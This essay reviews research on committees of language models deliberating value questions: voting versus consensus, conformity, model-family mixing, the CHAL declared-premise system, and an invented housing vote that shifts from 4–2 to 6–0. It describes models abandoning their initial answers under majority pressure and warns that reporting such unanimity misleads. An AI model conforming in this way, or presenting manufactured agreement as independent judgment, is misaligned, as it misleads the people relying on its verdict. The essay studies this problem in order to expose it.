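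Looking for dissent inside the models is not yet reliable enough to replace an initial ballot. *Silent Dissent* (2026) measured how strongly models represented the premise of their original answer when they gave in, and compared this with cases where the others had agreed with them. When models gave in, the signal was about a third stronger than in the agreement cases for Qwen3.5-4B and almost absent for Llama. Changing one measurement setting raised the figure for Qwen3.6-27B from 45% of the agreement level to 109%.

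#### Voting, consensus and the number of rounds

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that 20.6% of designs require the members to reach a consensus. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared three forms of consensus with four forms of voting. Each committee had three copies of the same Llama 3 model playing different experts. Under consensus, the copies talked until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed. Under voting, they talked for three rounds and then cast ballots. The table gives average scores for every method except one form of voting, which usually failed to produce a winner.

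| Test | 8B voting | 8B consensus | 70B voting | 70B consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| Multi-step questions | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Murder mysteries | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Based on the smaller model's results, Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge, where it led by an average of 2.8 points, and voting for reasoning, where it led by 13.2. The larger model's results support this only weakly. Voting led by an average of 4.4 points on the three reasoning tests, and almost all of that came from reading comprehension. The smaller model's very large gap on murder mysteries disappeared with the larger model, apparently because the smaller model had failed to follow instructions in the consensus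 runs. Voting also took an average of 3.4 rounds, compared with 1.4 for consensus.

None of this shows which method is better for a value question, but voting has an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. It records how many members disagreed, whereas a consensus rule keeps the discussion going until no one disagrees. A vote between fixed options can block a sensible compromise, so members should be able to propose an amended option before the final ballot.

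Approval voting, in which members could support as many answers as they liked, was the ballot that failed. Members approved so many answers that 59% of discussions on MMLU ended without a decision. On a policy question, a committee using this ballot could approve both banning and allowing something, which would not help a legislator much.

The same experiments support using independent drafts and short discussions. On the multi-step questions, having every member draft an answer before reading the others' raised accuracy by about 3.3 points. When members drafted separately and then saw only one another's solutions from the previous round, accuracy rose by 7.4 points. Longer discussions before voting slightly lowered accuracy overall, although it jumped at ten rounds. Critics who could read the discussion also challenged the final answer less often, with a 60% drop on the multi-step questions.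 Anyone who wants a second opinion on a committee's verdict should therefore get it before showing the reviewer the discussion.

#### Who sits on the committee, and who hears whom

Okawa found that mixed groups ended up less unanimous than uniform ones, which is a reason to use several model families. But mixing doesn't make a committee neutral. Keshmirian and colleagues found that same-model and mixed pairs shifted in opposite directions. Committee results should therefore include each family's votes as well as the total.

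Hiding which model wrote which message is easy and probably helps. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models followed a wrong majority 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about its members, and 16.7% of the time when the majority supposedly belonged to their own group. When the models reasoned before answering, the rates fell to 6.7% and 8.1%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

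Designers can also change how readily a member agrees with the others. Xu and colleagues told the stronger model to be less agreeable when it spoke last, which raised its influence by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points. That makes sense when one member is known to be more accurate. Value questions have no agreed ranking of members, so a designer who makes one member less agreeable is helping to choose the verdict.

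The same difficulty affects attempts to control who reads whom. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) built a system that measures how similar the members' conclusions and reasoning are after each round. A small trained program selects which messages each member reads next, and another adjusts how random that member's next answer is. With Qwen3-8B, the system averaged 72.3% on four mathematics tests, compared with 65.2% for a majority vote and 65.3% for ordinary debate. On four question-answering tests it scored 73.7%, compared with 68.2% and 65.5%. It also used about a third as much text as ordinary debate. Removing the program that selects messages generally hurt performance the most.

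Measuring similarity doesn't require an answer key, but training the selector does, because its reward depends on whether the group's final answer is correct. A developer who wanted such a selector for moral questions would have to reward something else. Rewarding agreement would train it to exclude dissenting models, and rewarding a match with human raters would train it to steer every discussion toward the raters' opinions. A fixed rule, such as having every model read at least one opposing answer, would avoid this problem, although these experiments didn't test one.

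#### Declared premises

Giovannelli and Kent's system, CHAL, makes some of the value judgments explicit. Each member sets out its position as a list of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. No claim may be stronger than the weakest item it rests on. The members attack one another's positions, and a separate adjudicator model scores every attack and reply for logic and for ethics. The user chooses the standard of logic, the ethical theory and the weight of each.

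Suppose an attack scores 0.8 for logic and 0.3 for ethics, while the reply scores 0.3 and 0.7. If only logic counts, the attack wins by 0.5, and if only ethics counts, the reply wins by 0.4. With equal weights, the attack leads by only 0.55 to 0.50, so the adjudicator would call the exchange unresolved unless the user had set a very low margin for victory.

In the main experiment, an Empiricist and a Supernaturalist debated whether free will exists. Each debater started every run from the same position, and each weighting of logic and ethics had ten debates. The Empiricist had the better record in eight debates when only logic counted and in all ten when logic and ethics counted equally. When only ethics counted, judged by a theory based on moral duties, the Supernaturalist had the better or equal record in nine.

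This reversal is smaller than the tally suggests. With ethics alone, the adjudicator left 73.2% of exchanges unresolved, compared with 7.8% with logic alone, because the members mostly weren't arguing about ethics. The two positions also finished those debates with the same average strength, 0.52. Still, someone who saw the results from only one setting would have wrongly concluded that the same position wins whatever the standard.

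Declaring premises also moves some value judgments to places where a user may not look. CHAL calculates the strength of a whole position by multiplying the average strength of its n claims by n/(n + 1), which rewards breadth. Ten claims of strength 0.6 score higher than three of strength 0.7 (0.55 to 0.53), but it's far from obvious that breadth makes a moral position better. Declared premises also don't stop drift. When only logic counted, the Supernaturalist often lost its claims about the soul and ended up arguing from neuroscience.

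One model, o4-mini, played every role in these debates, and the two topics closest to practical ethics (rights for AI and genetic modification of future generations) were each debated only once. The most useful lesson is to run the same discussion under several ethical standards and report which conclusions depend on the choice of standard.

### An invented example: from 4–2 to 6–0

In this invented example, a city asks a committee of six models, two copies each of A, B and C, whether current residents should have priority for public housing. A researcher takes a private ballot, runs the discussion, and then carries out some of the checks.

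| Run | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Private ballot | 4 | 2 |
| Ballot after reconsidering alone | 4 | 2 |
| Ballot after discussion | 6 | 0 |
| Ballot after discussion, with model C speaking first | 3 | 3 |
| Ballot after discussion in a new group that began 2 to 4 | 0 | 6 |

Both votes against come from the copies of model C. The researcher then shows the written arguments for both sides to 20 new copies of C that oppose the priority rule, and three switch. When the researcher shows the same arguments to another 20 such copies and also tells them that most of the committee is in favour, 14 switch.

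Reporting "6 to 0" would lead readers to think that six members had each judged the question and reached the same view. If each member were equally likely to vote yes or no, and voted independently, all six would vote yes in only one of 64 ballots, so readers would see strong evidence of a shared opinion. Four or more would vote yes in 34% of ballots, so the private ballot of 4 to 2 is hardly evidence of any leaning. If copies of the same model always vote alike, that ballot amounts to two models against one, and chance would produce a majority for yes half the time.

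The checks also show where the other two votes came from. Reconsideration didn't produce them, since the members kept their answers when they were alone. The result followed the starting majority in both groups, it changed when C spoke first, and the headcount moved far more copies than the arguments did. With so few runs these are only indications, and a real study would repeat each line of the table many times. But they all point toward conformity. A fair report to the city might read:

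> In a private ballot, four of six members supported priority for current residents, and both copies of model C opposed it. All six supported it after discussion, but the later agreement seems to reflect the initial majority and adds little support. The main argument in favour was that residents have paid for the housing through local taxes. The main objection, which no member answered, was that the rule would exclude people who have just fled violence elsewhere.

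The unanswered objection may be the most useful part of the whole exercise, and "6 to 0" would have left it out.

If the checks had shown that the group that began 2 to 4 also moved to yes, and that most copies of C switched without knowing the count, there would be stronger evidence that argument had changed minds. Even then, the report should begin with the private ballot and then name the argument that moved the dissenters, so that the city can decide whether that argument should have persuaded them.

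### From listing arguments to making decisions

The least demanding use of a committee is to list arguments, since this needs no verdict. If every member writes a private draft first, later conformity can't erase what the drafts contain. The list succeeds if it includes considerations that a person would want to know about. To justify the discussion, a developer should show that it adds arguments missing from the same amount of text written by models working alone. Models trained on similar material can overlook the same people or interests, so someone with experience of the issue should check even a long list for gaps.

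Advising requires more, because people may rely on a recommendation. The user should see the private ballot, the split by model family, the ethical premises, the strongest objection and the results of the checks. The developer should decide in advance how much a verdict may vary between runs before the committee has to answer "no settled view". Otherwise the developer will be tempted to keep the runs that agree. Conditional advice is often more honest. For example, a committee might favour the housing rule if the city cares most about existing ties and oppose it if the city cares most about urgent need. The cost is not always high. A five-round CHAL debate between two members cost about $2, although the number of exchanges grows roughly with the square of the number of members.

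Showing that a committee's verdicts are stable isn't enough to justify letting it make decisions. It might reach the same verdict in every order and from every starting point because all its members share a prejudice. Someone also has to choose the models, the premises and the voting rule, and those choices can determine who wins. The people affected are entitled to ask why those choices should bind them, and agreement among the models doesn't answer that question.

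The case for letting a committee decide is strongest when people have already settled the values and the models only have to apply them. For example, a forum might have published rules against harassment, with samples of what moderators should remove. Developers can then measure the committee's errors against past decisions, which serve as a partial answer key, and a user who loses can appeal to a person. When the values themselves are in dispute, as with euthanasia or the housing list, there is no answer key, so the people responsible should read the committee's arguments and make the decision themselves.
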